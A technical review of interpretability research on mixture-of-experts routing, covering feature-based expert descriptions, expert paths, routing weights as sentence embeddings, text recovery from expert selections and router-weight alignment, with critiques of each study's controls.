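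Suppose the two vectors in the toy table were features, one for the colon and one for nearby digits. Expert 1 has the highest logit of the unselected experts, so expert 2's margin is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The colon feature contributes 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 to this margin, and the digit feature contributes 0 − (−1) = 1. The digit feature therefore supports expert 2, although it adds nothing to expert 2's own logit.

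The estimate can still be wrong about which experts run. Without the digit feature, experts 1 and 2 would run, because expert 3 would drop below expert 2 and set the threshold instead. But the estimate gives expert 2 a margin of −0.5, which implies that it would not run. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that their score ignores changes in which expert sets the threshold.

To score a feature for an expert, they average its positive effects on tokens routed to that expert and subtract the same average over the other tokens. They then assign each feature to at most one expert, giving preference to the highest score, and keep the top 45 features for each expert.

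They also tried selecting features from the weights alone, by the cosine between the feature's direction and the expert's router row. Small feature sets chosen this way predicted routing less well than those chosen by the gradient method in all five layers of GPT-OSS-20B that they tested, but the difference vanished with large sets. The cosine doesn't reflect how often or how strongly a feature is active, so a well-aligned feature may rarely affect whether the expert is selected.

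Next, the method collects passages in which a chosen feature is active, some where the token went to the expert and some where it did not. The language model Claude Sonnet 5 reads these passages and writes one description of when the expert runs. For a randomly chosen expert in layer 12 of GPT-OSS-20B, the description covers words for injuries such as "bruised", notation in code and mathematics, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

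### How well features and descriptions predict routing

Before testing the descriptions, Lasy and colleagues checked how well the features predict routing. They trained a logistic regression for each expert and measured its F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted selections that are correct) and recall (the share of actual selections that are predicted). Macro-F1 is the average F1 over experts. Each regression on the hidden state used at most 128 active inputs per token.

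| Layer of GPT-OSS-20B | Variance the autoencoder misses | Macro-F1, features | Macro-F1, largest coordinates | Macro-F1, current token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 8% | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 12 | 14% | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 19% | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.73 comes from layer 12, where the lead over token identity is largest. In layer 16, the features do worse than the largest coordinates. In layer 11 of OLMoE they score 0.74, not far above the 0.68 of a probe on principal components.

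Lasy and colleagues attribute the failure in layer 16 to its autoencoder, which misses more variance than those in the other layers. But layer 4 has the best autoencoder and the second-worst prediction, so reconstruction quality cannot be the whole explanation. The autoencoders also process the hidden state before the layer's attention step, so their features lack whatever attention adds just before the router.

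The features' lead in the other layers may come partly from better compression. An autoencoder learns to rebuild the hidden state from a short list of entries, so that list should preserve more of the state than the 128 largest of its 2,880 coordinates do. The lead therefore does not show that the features match the concepts behind routing.

To score the descriptions, a second language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read each one together with 100 new passages. In 15 of them, highlighting marked the tokens that went to the expert. The other 85 contained none of the expert's tokens and had random highlights. The model judged whether any highlighted token matched the description, and the F1 of these judgements is the explanation score. These are the averages over five layers of GPT-OSS-20B:

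| Basis of the prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Always answering "selected" | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 |
| Description written from frequent tokens | 0.35 |
| Description written from frequent pairs of tokens | 0.42 |
| Description written from whole passages | 0.42 |
| Description written from passages grouped by feature | 0.49 |

The paper claims about 65% higher accuracy than token statistics, based on the improvement from 0.30 to 0.49, though the *RouterInterp* conference abstract gives 57%. About 0.12 of the 0.19 gain came from having a language model write descriptions at all, and the features added the other 0.07. In OLMoE, the method scored 0.60, against 0.34 for the token list. Descriptions made with the method from *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee), which uses what an expert adds to the hidden state, scored 0.38 in GPT-OSS-20B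 and 0.31 in OLMoE.

A score of 0.49 is well above chance but leaves a lot unexplained. Slightly sparser autoencoders scored nearly the same, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.64. More than half of the passages that the descriptions picked out did not contain the expert's tokens, and the descriptions missed about a third of all the passages that did.

The test is also easier than explaining one routing decision. An expert in GPT-OSS-20B processes about one token in eight, so if selections were independent, only 1.4% of 32-token passages would contain none of its tokens. Passages that never use the expert are therefore likely to be unusual, and a description of broad subject matter could rule many of them out. Near misses, in which the same feature is active but the token goes to other experts, are harder. The describing model received such cases, but the scoring does not single them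 out.

In 150 examples from 25 experts, the scorer agreed with a human rater 86% of the time, while two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time. This shows that the scorer applies the descriptions much as people would, but not that the described features cause the routing. Showing that would require removing a feature from the hidden state, running the mixture-of-experts model and checking whether the token goes to a different expert.

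### One domain or many fragments

The example expert for injuries, notation, brand names and diodes fits poorly with the common view that each expert handles one coherent field, such as medicine. Lasy and colleagues call this view the Domain Specialisation Hypothesis. They propose instead the Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis, under which an expert handles a collection of narrow, mostly unrelated topics. Under both hypotheses, each expert has to handle many narrow topics, because text contains far more of them than a layer has experts.

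The name comes from superposition, the idea that a network stores more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons. Sharing does little harm if the features are rarely active together. Lasy and colleagues argue that the same should hold for experts. Diodes and bruises rarely occur in the same context, so one expert can process both with little interference.

This is plausible, but anatomy and diseases may need similar processing, and an expert that handled both could reuse its parameters. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by similar meaning or by the processing they need. If the interference argument is right, an expert's features should be active together unusually rarely, which can be measured without judging whether their topics are related.

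Their second argument is that load balancing prevents experts from specializing in a field. A single text mostly stays within one field. If a training batch consists of a few medical texts, a balancing loss still pushes the router to spread their tokens over all experts instead of sending them to a medical expert.

The strength of this effect depends on the batch size. OLMoE trained on batches of about 4 million tokens, enough to cover many fields, and the batch size of GPT-OSS is not public. The argument also doesn't rule out experts that each have a single, easily described role. For example, a router could balance medical texts by sending nouns to one expert and verbs to another, and each expert would then process tokens from all fields.

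This distinction also limits what counts by source can show. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 collections, such as GitHub, PubMed and legal texts, through GPT-OSS-20B. Most experts received tokens from each collection at or below the collection's share of the whole, although a few received far more from particular collections. This pattern is very different from what experts devoted to one field would show, but experts devoted to one grammatical role might produce it.

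Some experts do appear to specialise. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* that routing depends on the language in early and late layers but is similar across languages in middle layers. Lasy and colleagues reply that an expert with a preference for Spanish can still do many other things. They are right, but this also makes their hypothesis harder to refute, since hardly any expert will have only one use.

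### Eleven clusters among twenty features

The main evidence for superposed specialisation is a count of topics per expert. Lasy and colleagues took each expert's 20 most predictive features and had a language model describe each one. They converted the descriptions into vectors with a sentence-embedding model and grouped the vectors into about 50 clusters with k-means. An expert's score is the number of clusters its 20 features fall into.

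If all 20 features belonged to one cluster, the score would be 1. Random assignment to 50 equal clusters would give 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, on average. The average score was 11.3 in layer 20 of GPT-OSS-20B and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues conclude that experts span many unrelated topics but keep some thematic coherence.

Both reference points depend on assumptions that may not hold. A coherent field could span several of the 50 clusters. Anatomy, diseases and surgery could each have their own, so a medical expert might score 4 or 5. The random baseline of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size. If ten of the 50 clusters contained 80% of the features, random assignment would give only 11.9, close to what Lasy and colleagues observed. Shuffling the chosen features among the experts and counting the clusters again would give the right baseline, and might show that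 the experts have no thematic coherence.

The count also gives every feature the same importance. An expert with ten features in one cluster and one in each of ten others scores 11, although half of its features share a topic. Weighting each cluster by the number of tokens it sends to the expert would show whether one topic dominates.

Assigning each feature to at most one expert may also raise the count. If four experts share a field, each expert's list contains only some of that field's features, and less typical features fill the remaining places.

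Alternatively, the experts may be coherent but the features may be the wrong units for describing them. Suppose an expert responds to tokens that complete a name. If the autoencoder has no feature for this, it might represent the pattern through separate features for microscope brands, chemical compounds and football clubs. Their descriptions would fall into different clusters even though the expert has one role. Errors in the descriptions would also increase the spread. A language model can infer different topics from two passages that activate the same feature, so part of the spread may be noise. Describing each feature twice, from separate sets of passages, would show how much the descriptions vary for this reason.

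Wang and colleagues, who trace expert usage to the geometry of hidden states, suggest a simpler reading. Any row in a linear router assigns positive scores to half of the space of hidden states and negative scores to the other half, and a large dictionary will have unrelated features in both. Even a random row should therefore produce a mixed list. Applying the same procedure to a random router would be a good control, since small models with fixed random routers predict text almost as well as models with learned ones. If the random router's experts also averaged 11 clusters, the result would be weak evidence of what training does.

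The example descriptions and the counts by source are both evidence against the idea of one expert per subject. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) also suggests that single experts may be polysemantic, though only from manual inspection of a handful of attribution graphs, which map how a model's components influence its output. It is unclear whether training groups unrelated topics together for a reason, or whether this just happens when a few linear scores divide up a very large number of topics.

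### Expert paths

Ye and colleagues also regard single experts as polysemantic, but they respond by studying a token's expert path, which is the sequence of its top-scoring experts across several layers. They ran about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text through GPT-OSS-20B and grouped the tokens that had the same top expert in every layer from 8 to 16.

The groups they show are coherent. One consists of English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contains "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. A third contains "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese for blood lipids and the Spanish for fat. Ye and colleagues describe these as typical of thousands of groups, but they do not report what share of all tokens belongs to such a group.

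If each expert handles several unrelated topics, paths through several layers would be more specific than single experts. Suppose an expert in one layer handles injuries and diodes, and an expert in the next handles injuries and brand names. Tokens that visit both are probably about injuries. Each further layer rules out more of the other possible topics.

This works even if the collections are arbitrary. If every layer assigned each of the 131,072 features in a GPT-OSS-20B dictionary to one of 32 experts at random, an expert would receive 4,096 unrelated features. A two-layer path would have 128 features and a three-layer path 4, while most four-layer paths would have none. Nine-layer paths would then be almost perfectly monosemantic even though the assignment was meaningless. Coherent paths are therefore not evidence of well-organised routing, though they are compatible with it.

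Random assignment could also produce groups that mix languages. It would keep "overseas" and its two Chinese equivalents together if one feature responds to all three. Bandarkar and colleagues found similar routing across languages in middle layers, where these paths run. The groups may therefore reflect meaning already present in the hidden states, which any sufficiently fine grouping of similar states would pick up.

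### Would any fine partition look coherent?

The clusters that Ye and colleagues used to compare token types also serve as a control here. The blind part and the whole hidden state have no expert paths of their own, so 32 k-means clusters per layer replace the 32 experts. Ye and colleagues sampled 100 groups of tokens with matching clusters for each of the visible part, the blind part and the whole state, then removed the groups that an automated judge found uninterpretable.

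At least 95% of the groups passed in all three cases. By this standard, other fine partitions of the hidden states also look coherent, so coherence alone does not set the router's part of the hidden state apart. However, visible-part groups mix different tokens (4.3 types in a sample of ten), while blind-part groups mostly repeat a single token (1.1 types).

The blind part was also divided into 32⁹ possible groups, but it produced no clusters of different words with a shared meaning. This rules out the simplest objection, that having so many possible groups is enough to produce such clusters. Several other explanations remain possible.

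The part of the hidden state that the router can see has at most 32 dimensions. That is too few to keep all tokens far apart, so its clusters may mix tokens for that reason alone. Comparing it with either a random 32-dimensional slice of the hidden state or the 32 principal components with the largest variance would show whether the router's own directions are special.

The groups may also differ in size. Ye and colleagues do not report the sizes, and the number of possible groups, 32⁹, is a poor guide to how many occur. Comparing the methods at equal group size would rule out the possibility that one only produces finer groups than another.

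The judge may have been too lenient. Every kind of group had a pass rate of at least 95%, which is too high to show differences in coherence, and there is no pass rate for randomly mixed tokens to compare with. A stricter test would add one token from another group to each sample and ask the judge to find it.

Finally, the control uses k-means to group the visible parts by distance instead of using expert paths, which record only the highest-scoring expert in each layer. The figure of 4.3 therefore describes the information available to the router, not the paths that resulted from it.

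Paths still need a control like the one Bistras and Johnson ran on the outputs of experts in one layer of Gemma 4. They trained a small dictionary for each expert, then repeated the training with the links between experts and dictionaries reshuffled for each text. The dictionaries explained 52% of the variance in the outputs with fixed links and 39% with reshuffled ones, so dividing tokens by expert works better than dividing them arbitrarily. Part of this gain comes from the architecture, since each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions.

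Even if paths pass such tests, there are too many to describe one by one. Layers 8 to 16 of GPT-OSS-20B have 288 experts but about 35 trillion possible paths. Using each method to check the other would be more practical. If the descriptions of the nine experts along a path are accurate, their overlap should predict which tokens take it, and a path whose tokens fit none of the overlaps would expose a gap in the descriptions.

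## Routing vectors as sentence embeddings

The routing weights that determine which experts process a token might also describe a whole text. If a model routes sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, comparing their routing vectors should show how similar the sentences are. Li and Zhou (2024) tested this idea in *Your Mixture-of-Experts LLM Is Secretly an Embedding Model for Free*, using three open models without further training.

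### What a sentence embedding is for

A sentence embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text. Software compares two texts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, so a search engine can compute the vectors of a million documents once and later find the ones closest to a query's vector. A good embedding places texts with similar meanings close together even if they share few words.

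The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) is a standard collection of tests for such vectors. Li and Zhou report results for six of its task types, on 20 datasets:

| Task | What the embeddings have to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Let a simple classifier predict a label, such as a tweet's sentiment | Accuracy |
| Clustering | Group texts by topic | V-measure, the agreement with the true groups |
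| Pair classification | Separate paraphrases from other pairs | Average precision |
| Reranking | Place relevant texts above irrelevant ones | Mean average precision |
| Semantic textual similarity (STS) | Order sentence pairs by similarity as human raters do | Spearman rank correlation |
| Summarisation | Order summaries by quality as human raters do | Spearman rank correlation |

MTEB also tests retrieval, the task of finding relevant documents in a large collection. Li and Zhou list retrieval among their tasks but report no scores for it, although search is one of the main uses of embeddings.

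All the scores have a maximum of 100, but their chance levels differ. An uninformative embedding would score about 0 on STS. The three classification datasets have three, six and two classes, so random guessing would average 33 across them.

### From routing weights to a similarity score

Li and Zhou run a text through the model and take the last token's routing weights in every layer. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last one has access to the whole text. The weights come from a softmax over all the experts in a layer, including those that do not run. Li and Zhou concatenate these weights across layers to form the routing vector, which has 1,024 entries for OLMoE (16 layers of 64 experts), 1,440 for Qwen1.5-MoE (24 layers of 60) and 1,792 for DeepSeekMoE-16B (28 layers of 64). The baseline is the last token's hidden state in the final layer, a common embedding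 for models of this kind.

Suppose the last tokens of two sentences reach the toy router as (1, 0.5, 3) and (0.5, 1, 3). The cosine similarity of these hidden states is 0.98. The softmax over all four experts gives routing weights of (0.49, 0.30, 0.18, 0.02) and (0.18, 0.29, 0.49, 0.04), whose cosine similarity is 0.73. The large third coordinate, which both states share, accounts for most of the similarity between the hidden states but has no effect on the similarity between the routing weights.

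Layers that put most of their weight on one expert have more influence on the cosine similarity between routing vectors. In a layer with 64 experts, the weights have a squared length of 1/64 if they are all equal, and of 1 if one expert receives all the weight. A layer that concentrates its weight on one expert can therefore contribute up to 64 times as much to the cosine as a layer that spreads it evenly.

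Li and Zhou combine the two embeddings in two ways. One simply joins the hidden state h and the routing vector r into a longer vector. The other adds their similarities:

s = cos(h, h′) + α cos(r, r′)

where h′ and r′ belong to the second text and α sets how much the routing weights count. They suggest that adding similarities works better because it avoids having to fuse two different kinds of vector. But the sum is also the inner product of two joined vectors, in which h has length 1 and r has length √α. The two methods therefore differ only in how much each part counts. The October 2024 version of the paper gives neither the value of α nor the data used to choose it. If Li and Zhou chose it on the test datasets, the summed scores are somewhat too high.

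They also test each method with and without the PromptEOL template, `This sentence: "[text]" means in one word:`. With the template, the model uses the last token's hidden state to predict a one-word summary of the text instead of whatever might follow it.

### Useful in combination, weak alone

These are the averages over the six tasks:

| Model | Prompt | Hidden state | Routing weights | Joined | Summed |
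|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | None | 35.4 | 35.9 | 40.0 | 43.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | None | 35.2 | 29.5 | 39.4 | 42.3 |
| OLMoE | None | 36.3 | 38.1 | 41.0 | 42.7 |
| DeepSeekMoE-16B | PromptEOL | 42.3 | 44.0 | 50.4 | 53.3 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | PromptEOL | 51.7 | 42.1 | 51.4 | 55.0 |
| OLMoE | PromptEOL | 53.7 | 42.4 | 52.7 | 55.2 |

Routing weights can supplement the hidden state, but they are not competitive alone. Without a prompt, they do about as well as the hidden state in two models, but both embeddings are poor. With PromptEOL, they score about ten points lower than the hidden state in Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE. GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word one fixed vector, averages 45.9 on the same tasks, which is higher than routing weights alone score in any row of the table.

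Adding the routing similarity to the hidden-state similarity gives the best average in every row, but the gain is much less uniform across tasks. The next table shows how many points the routing similarity adds to the hidden state's score on each task with PromptEOL.

| Task | DeepSeekMoE-16B | Qwen1.5-MoE | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 |
| Clustering | +9.9 | +8.8 | +3.6 |
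| Pair classification | +22.2 | −2.1 | −0.8 |
| Reranking | +17.9 | −0.3 | +2.1 |
| STS | +11.0 | +5.4 | +1.7 |
| Summarisation | +4.8 | +8.1 | +2.8 |

The two largest gains, both for DeepSeekMoE, are measured against doubtful baselines. On two of the three reranking datasets, its hidden state has the same score with and without the prompt (43.75 and 45.23), which suggests a copying error. For the other two models, the prompt raises reranking scores by more than ten points. On one of the two pair-classification datasets, DeepSeekMoE's hidden state scores 36.7 with the prompt, compared with about 82 for the other models. The paper's largest headline gain, 26% for DeepSeekMoE with PromptEOL, depends heavily on these numbers.

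Li and Zhou do not explain how they adapted the sum for classification and clustering, where MTEB's usual methods take vectors as input, not similarities between pairs. On toxic comments, a test with two classes, Qwen1.5-MoE's unprompted hidden state scores 59.4, its routing weights 53.5 and the joined vector 53.9, but the sum scores 70.5. It is hard to see how nearly uninformative routing weights could add eleven points. The jump might come from a different classifier, if the sum required one.

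The evidence is clearest on STS, because the task is to compare pairs and the sum applies directly. Without a prompt, Qwen1.5-MoE scores 28.4 with the hidden state, 24.0 with routing weights, and 45.8 with the sum. The other two models gain about 14 points. Routing weights help most where the hidden-state baseline is weak. With the prompt, the gains shrink in all three models, and OLMoE, which has the best hidden-state embedding, gains the least.

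### A partial replication and the missing comparison

*Rethinking Sparse Mixture of Experts from a Unified Perspective* (Do, Le and Tran, 2025) is the closest to a replication, testing the same three models on the same six task types with PromptEOL. Routing weights alone averaged 38 to 42. The combination averaged 48.7 for OLMoE, 47.9 for Qwen1.5-MoE and 48.0 for DeepSeekMoE, compared with 48.0, 45.4 and 44.0 for the unmodified models. The combination again scored higher than the unmodified model, but its scores were five to seven points lower than in the original paper. This may be because Do and colleagues joined the vectors instead of summing similarities. They do not say which they did, but their combination does worse than the unmodified model on classification, as Li and Zhou's joined vectors did.

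These figures also support the suspicion about DeepSeekMoE's baselines. The unmodified scores on reranking and pair classification are 7 to 14 points lower than Li and Zhou's for the other two models, but about 8 and 11 points higher for DeepSeekMoE.

Do and colleagues instead propose getting better embeddings from routing by changing how the model selects experts. Their method ranks all the token-expert pairs in a text together and keeps the highest-scoring ones, so some tokens get more experts than others. Each pair's score combines a softmax over the experts with a score that compares tokens competing for the same expert. This raised the averages to between 52 and 53.4 without training. However, the method uses the router to change the computation, so its success isn't evidence that routing weights describe sentences well.

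Li and Zhou also compare their method with trained embedding models. Their summed scores of 53 to 55 with PromptEOL are close to those of supervised SimCSE (53.5) and coCondenser (54.6), which both date from 2021 and build on BERT, a far smaller language model. On STS, supervised SimCSE does better, scoring 80.0 against 74.6 for the best sum.

There seems to be no published comparison of routing weights with the trained embedding models of 2025 and 2026, so "competitive" means competitive with models from 2021. Developers now train mixtures of experts to produce embeddings, as in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models* (2025). Routing weights have the advantage of needing no training, but a fair comparison would have to include such models and a retrieval test.

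### How different are the two embeddings?

Li and Zhou attribute the gain to routing weights and hidden states capturing different aspects of a text. They group texts with k-means, once using routing weights and once using hidden states. The two groupings have an adjusted mutual information of 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 means the groupings are identical.

They then score 6,216 sentence pairs from the STS12 dataset with nine prompts, which ask for a one-word summary or for the sentence's style, sentiment, complexity and so on. For each prompt and embedding, they compute the similarity of every pair, and then correlate the resulting lists:

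- routing weights under two different prompts: 0.63 on average
- hidden states under two different prompts: 0.52
- routing weights against hidden states: 0.51

Li and Zhou interpret the 0.51 as a sign that the two embeddings capture largely unrelated aspects of the data. But hidden states from two different prompts differ from each other almost as much, so by this measure a second prompt would complement the hidden state about as well as the routing weights do. They do not report the obvious control of combining the hidden states from two prompts.

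The paper calls routing weights more robust because they correlate more highly across prompts than hidden states do. Their scores on five STS datasets also varied less between prompts. This is useful when someone has to choose a prompt without knowing which works best. However, the prompts ask for different things. The hidden state should change depending on whether the model is about to produce "positive" or "complex", so some of its instability is just the model following instructions.

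The paper's most direct evidence that the two embeddings are complementary is an error analysis. Of the sentence pairs that at least one embedding ranks badly, usually more than half are ranked well by the other. This is weak evidence, because two noisy versions of the same embedding could easily produce the same result. If both embeddings fail equally often, the result only requires that they share fewer than two thirds of each one's failures.

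Li and Zhou also list a few pairs on which only one embedding succeeds, and conclude that hidden states are better at formal consistency and routing weights at paraphrases and synonyms. But one pair that only the hidden state gets right also involves synonyms, replacing "scarcely comparable" with "hardly comparable" and "standards" with "norms".

### Does the gain come from the routers or from the layers?

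A layer's router logits are a linear projection of its normalised hidden state, so they cannot contain any information that the hidden state lacks. But Li and Zhou compare routing weights from every layer with a hidden state from the last layer only. The final hidden state is specialised for predicting the next token, and earlier layers may represent the meaning of a sentence better. The routing weights may therefore help because they include information from earlier layers, in which case another summary of those layers might work equally well.

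Another possible explanation is that routing removes differences between hidden states that have little to do with meaning. Every direction of the hidden state affects cosine similarity in proportion to its size, whether or not it relates to meaning, but most directions don't affect the router's logits. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that similar hidden states give similar logits, but different hidden states sometimes do too. Routing similarity could therefore be better than hidden-state similarity even within one layer, without any new information, as in the toy example with the large shared coordinate. Subtracting the average hidden state before taking the cosine would remove a shared component more directly, but this simple control is also missing from the paper.

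Li and Zhou report some results for hidden states from several layers of DeepSeekMoE with PromptEOL. They averaged the hidden states over layers, tokens or both, and report the mean score across the five datasets STS12 to STS16.

| Embedding | Tokens | Layers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state | Last | Last | 60.4 |
| Hidden state | Last | All, averaged | 55.0 |
| Hidden state | All, averaged | Last | 32.8 |
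| Hidden state | All, averaged | All, averaged | 56.3 |
| Routing weights | Last | All, concatenated | 61.2 |
| Routing weights | All, averaged | All, concatenated | 46.0 |
| Best combination | Last | Both of the above | 71.8 |

They conclude that routing weights capture something that hidden states alone cannot replicate. Averaging the last token's hidden state over layers lowers the score, which counts against the simplest version of the layer-pooling objection. But when the hidden states are averaged over all tokens, adding the other layers raises the score by more than 23 points, so using more layers can make a large difference.

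The comparison is also uneven. Averaging mixes all the layers into one vector, dominated by the layers with the largest hidden states, whereas the routing vector keeps every layer separate. And the experiment tests multi-layer hidden states only on their own, so it doesn't provide a control for the claim that adding routing weights improves the final hidden state. A matching test would add the similarity of earlier hidden states to that of the final one, with the same freedom to choose α. Finally, DeepSeekMoE is the only model whose routing weights roughly match its hidden state on STS when both use the prompt. In OLMoE, the routing weights score 54.3 and the hidden state scores 72.9.

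The paper has no control with random projections, which would replace each router with a random matrix of the same size, apply the same softmax and concatenate the results. Random projections preserve similarity well. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.5, their projections onto 64 random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.1 of that, and averaging over 16 layers reduces the error to about 0.02. The softmax would distort these values somewhat. If random matrices improved the hidden state as much as the real routers do, the gain would come from the extra layers, but if the real routers did better, they would have learned to respond to directions that matter for meaning.

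Ye and colleagues suggest that routing weights help because routing removes surface features and leaves the core meaning. They base this on finding little information about token identity in the router-visible component of middle layers. With PromptEOL, though, the last token is normally the colon at the end of the template, whatever the sentence was, so there is no difference in that token's identity to remove. Everything that distinguishes the sentences has to reach the colon through attention. The explanation could still apply to traces of the sentence's wording that attention carries to the colon, but Ye and colleagues did not probe for those.

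### A fairer control from reasoning models

*Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) studies a different task but includes the kind of control that the embedding experiments lack. It asks whether router logits in Qwen3-30B-A3B show what the model is doing while it reasons through a problem. The study split 330 generated solutions to mathematics problems into 78,955 short segments, and GPT-5.5 labelled each segment as planning, execution, restatement, recall of a fact, reflection or conclusion. The study then tested whether linear probes could predict the label of single tokens in problems not seen in training.

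| Input to the probe | Entries | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Router logits, layer 12 | 128 | 0.608 |
| Router logits, layers 8–16 | 1,152 | 0.659 |
| Hidden state, layer 14 | 2,048 | 0.658 |
| Hidden states, layers 8–16, compressed | 1,152 | 0.657 |

Always predicting the most common label would score 0.096, so a single layer's logits contain a lot of information about the current step. Nine layers of logits match the best single hidden state. The control in the last row uses hidden states from the same nine layers, each compressed to its first 128 principal components, and the result is practically identical.

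For this task, the router's directions are therefore no better or worse than the directions in which the hidden state varies most. Using more layers raises the logits' score, but only to the level that one complete hidden state already reaches, probably because each router responds to at most 128 dimensions and combining layers makes up for that limit. The result may not hold for sentence embeddings compared by plain cosine similarity, which cannot give more weight to useful directions as a trained probe can.

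The logits reflect more than the wording. When the probes classified whole segments with some neighbouring context, they scored 0.709 using routing, 0.624 using input embeddings and 0.566 using word statistics. A probe on expert selections from four layers scored 0.701 on new texts from the same dataset and 0.561 on other datasets, which include code, science and commonsense questions. All the labels come from one language model, and Wang, Fayyaz and Peng did not check them against human judgement.

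They also tested whether the experts associated with a behaviour affect it. Across four models and four benchmarks, blocking experts associated with planning shortened the output by a median of 30.4%, while accuracy never fell by more than 0.5 points. Blocking the same number of random experts made the output longer in 14 of 16 cases. Most of the reduction came after the model had found its first answer, when it would normally have planned another round of checks.

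### Recovering the text from expert selections

Sentence embeddings compress a text into one vector. Nuriyev and Kulp instead kept the expert selections of every token and tried to recover the text from them, treating the selections as data that might leak from a server. Earlier attacks had recovered text from ordinary sentence embeddings, but expert selections contain much less detail than embeddings do.

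Nuriyev and Kulp ran 100 million tokens of web text through GPT-OSS-20B in passages of 32 tokens and recorded the four experts selected for each token in each of the 24 layers. They encoded each selection as a list of 32 zeros and ones, with a one for each selected expert. They then trained two decoders to recover the tokens from these lists. One, a small three-layer network, predicted each token from its own selections alone. The other, a transformer, also used the selections for the other tokens in the passage, both before and after it. They tested both decoders on 10 million new tokens.

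| Decoder | Correct token ranked first | Correct token in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 63.1% | 84.3% |
| Whole passage | 91.2% | 94.8% |

The difference of 28 points comes from context. If a token's own selections leave several candidates, the neighbouring words often narrow them to one. Replacing some of the selected experts with random ones lowered the accuracy but did not prevent reconstruction.

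These results do not imply that routing weights make good embeddings, because a representation can preserve nearly everything about a text and still place similar sentences far apart. The decoder also learned from 100 million examples and received the expert selections for every token, whereas Li and Zhou use one token per text and no training.

The high accuracy is consistent with the finding of Ye and colleagues that middle layers route with little regard to token identity, because the decoder also used the first and last layers. Each layer also needs to supply very little information on average. Identifying a token among the 201,088 in the model's vocabulary takes at most 17.6 bits, while Nuriyev and Kulp estimate that the selections for one token have a total entropy of up to 206 bits, or about 8.6 bits per layer. If the layers provided independent information, 0.73 bits from each would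 be enough to identify the token, less than a tenth of the 8.6-bit estimate. In practice, the information from different layers overlaps, so some layers have to contribute more.

The same data are weak evidence that the middle layers route by something else. The selections in layers 1 to 7 share a lot of information with one another, while those around layer 11 share less with both early and late layers. Nuriyev and Kulp rightly treat these estimates as qualitative, because two layers have about 1.3 billion possible pairs of selections, far more than the number of tokens they ran.

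Training the decoder on the middle layers alone would test this. If Ye and colleagues are right, a decoder given only one token's expert selections from layers 8 to 16 should fall well short of 63%. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure reconstruction from a subset of layers, because each subset would require training a new decoder.

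## What a router score predicts about the selected expert

Expert selections carry enough information to recover most of a text, but they don't show what an expert does with a token. A high router logit could mean that the expert's neurons respond strongly, that its output is large, or that running it improves the prediction. Any of these can be true without the others.

In most current models, each neuron k of an expert has a gate vector aₖ, an up vector bₖ and an output vector dₖ. It adds the following to the expert's output:

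SiLU(aₖ · x) (bₖ · x) dₖ

A neuron's preactivations, the inner products aₖ · x and bₖ · x, can both be large in magnitude while its output is small. SiLU is a smooth function that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and hardly changes large positive ones, so if the preactivations are −10 and 10, the neuron multiplies dₖ by only about −0.005. Two highly active neurons with opposite output vectors can also cancel out, leaving a small output despite the strong response. Even a large output can make the prediction worse. In the toy training step, the router selected expert 2 with a weight of 0.38 even though that expert's output increased the loss.

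### Rows and neurons learn from the same tokens

The gradient on a router row is a multiple of the hidden state x. Ahrac and colleagues point out that the same is true of the selected expert's input weights. If g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂bₖ = pᵢ (g · dₖ) SiLU(aₖ · x) x

∂L/∂aₖ = pᵢ (g · dₖ) (bₖ · x) SiLU′(aₖ · x) x

The neurons of an unselected expert get no gradient from the token. Row i of the router matrix and the gate and up vectors of expert i therefore each become a weighted sum of the hidden states that expert i processed, plus its random initial value.

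Suppose expert 1 in the toy model has a neuron with gate vector (1, 0, 0) and up vector (0, 1, 0), and increasing the neuron's output would reduce the loss (g · dₖ = −1). After a step of size 0.1 on the state x = (1, 0.5, 3), the gate vector becomes (1.03, 0.01, 0.09) and the up vector becomes (0.05, 1.02, 0.14). Both move towards x, as row 1 did in the same step. If g · dₖ were 1, both would move away from x while row 1 still moved towards it.

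An expert's router row and its neurons may not align even when they are built from the same token states, because each can add or subtract a given state. If an expert processes the states (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its row might add the first and subtract the second, giving (1, −1, 0), while a neuron adds both, giving (1, 1, 0). These vectors are perpendicular. Ahrac and colleagues predict only a statistical tendency towards alignment.

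### Experts with similar rows often have similar gate weights

Lo and colleagues had already found a link between router rows and expert weights in trained models. For every pair of experts in a layer, they computed the cosine between the two router rows. They then computed the cosines between the two experts' average gate vectors, average up vectors and average output vectors. The table shows the squared correlation between the row cosines and each set of expert cosines, averaged over layers. The last column gives the value expected for unrelated, independent pairs.

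| Model | Gate vectors | Up vectors | Output vectors | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0005 |
| Grok-1 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

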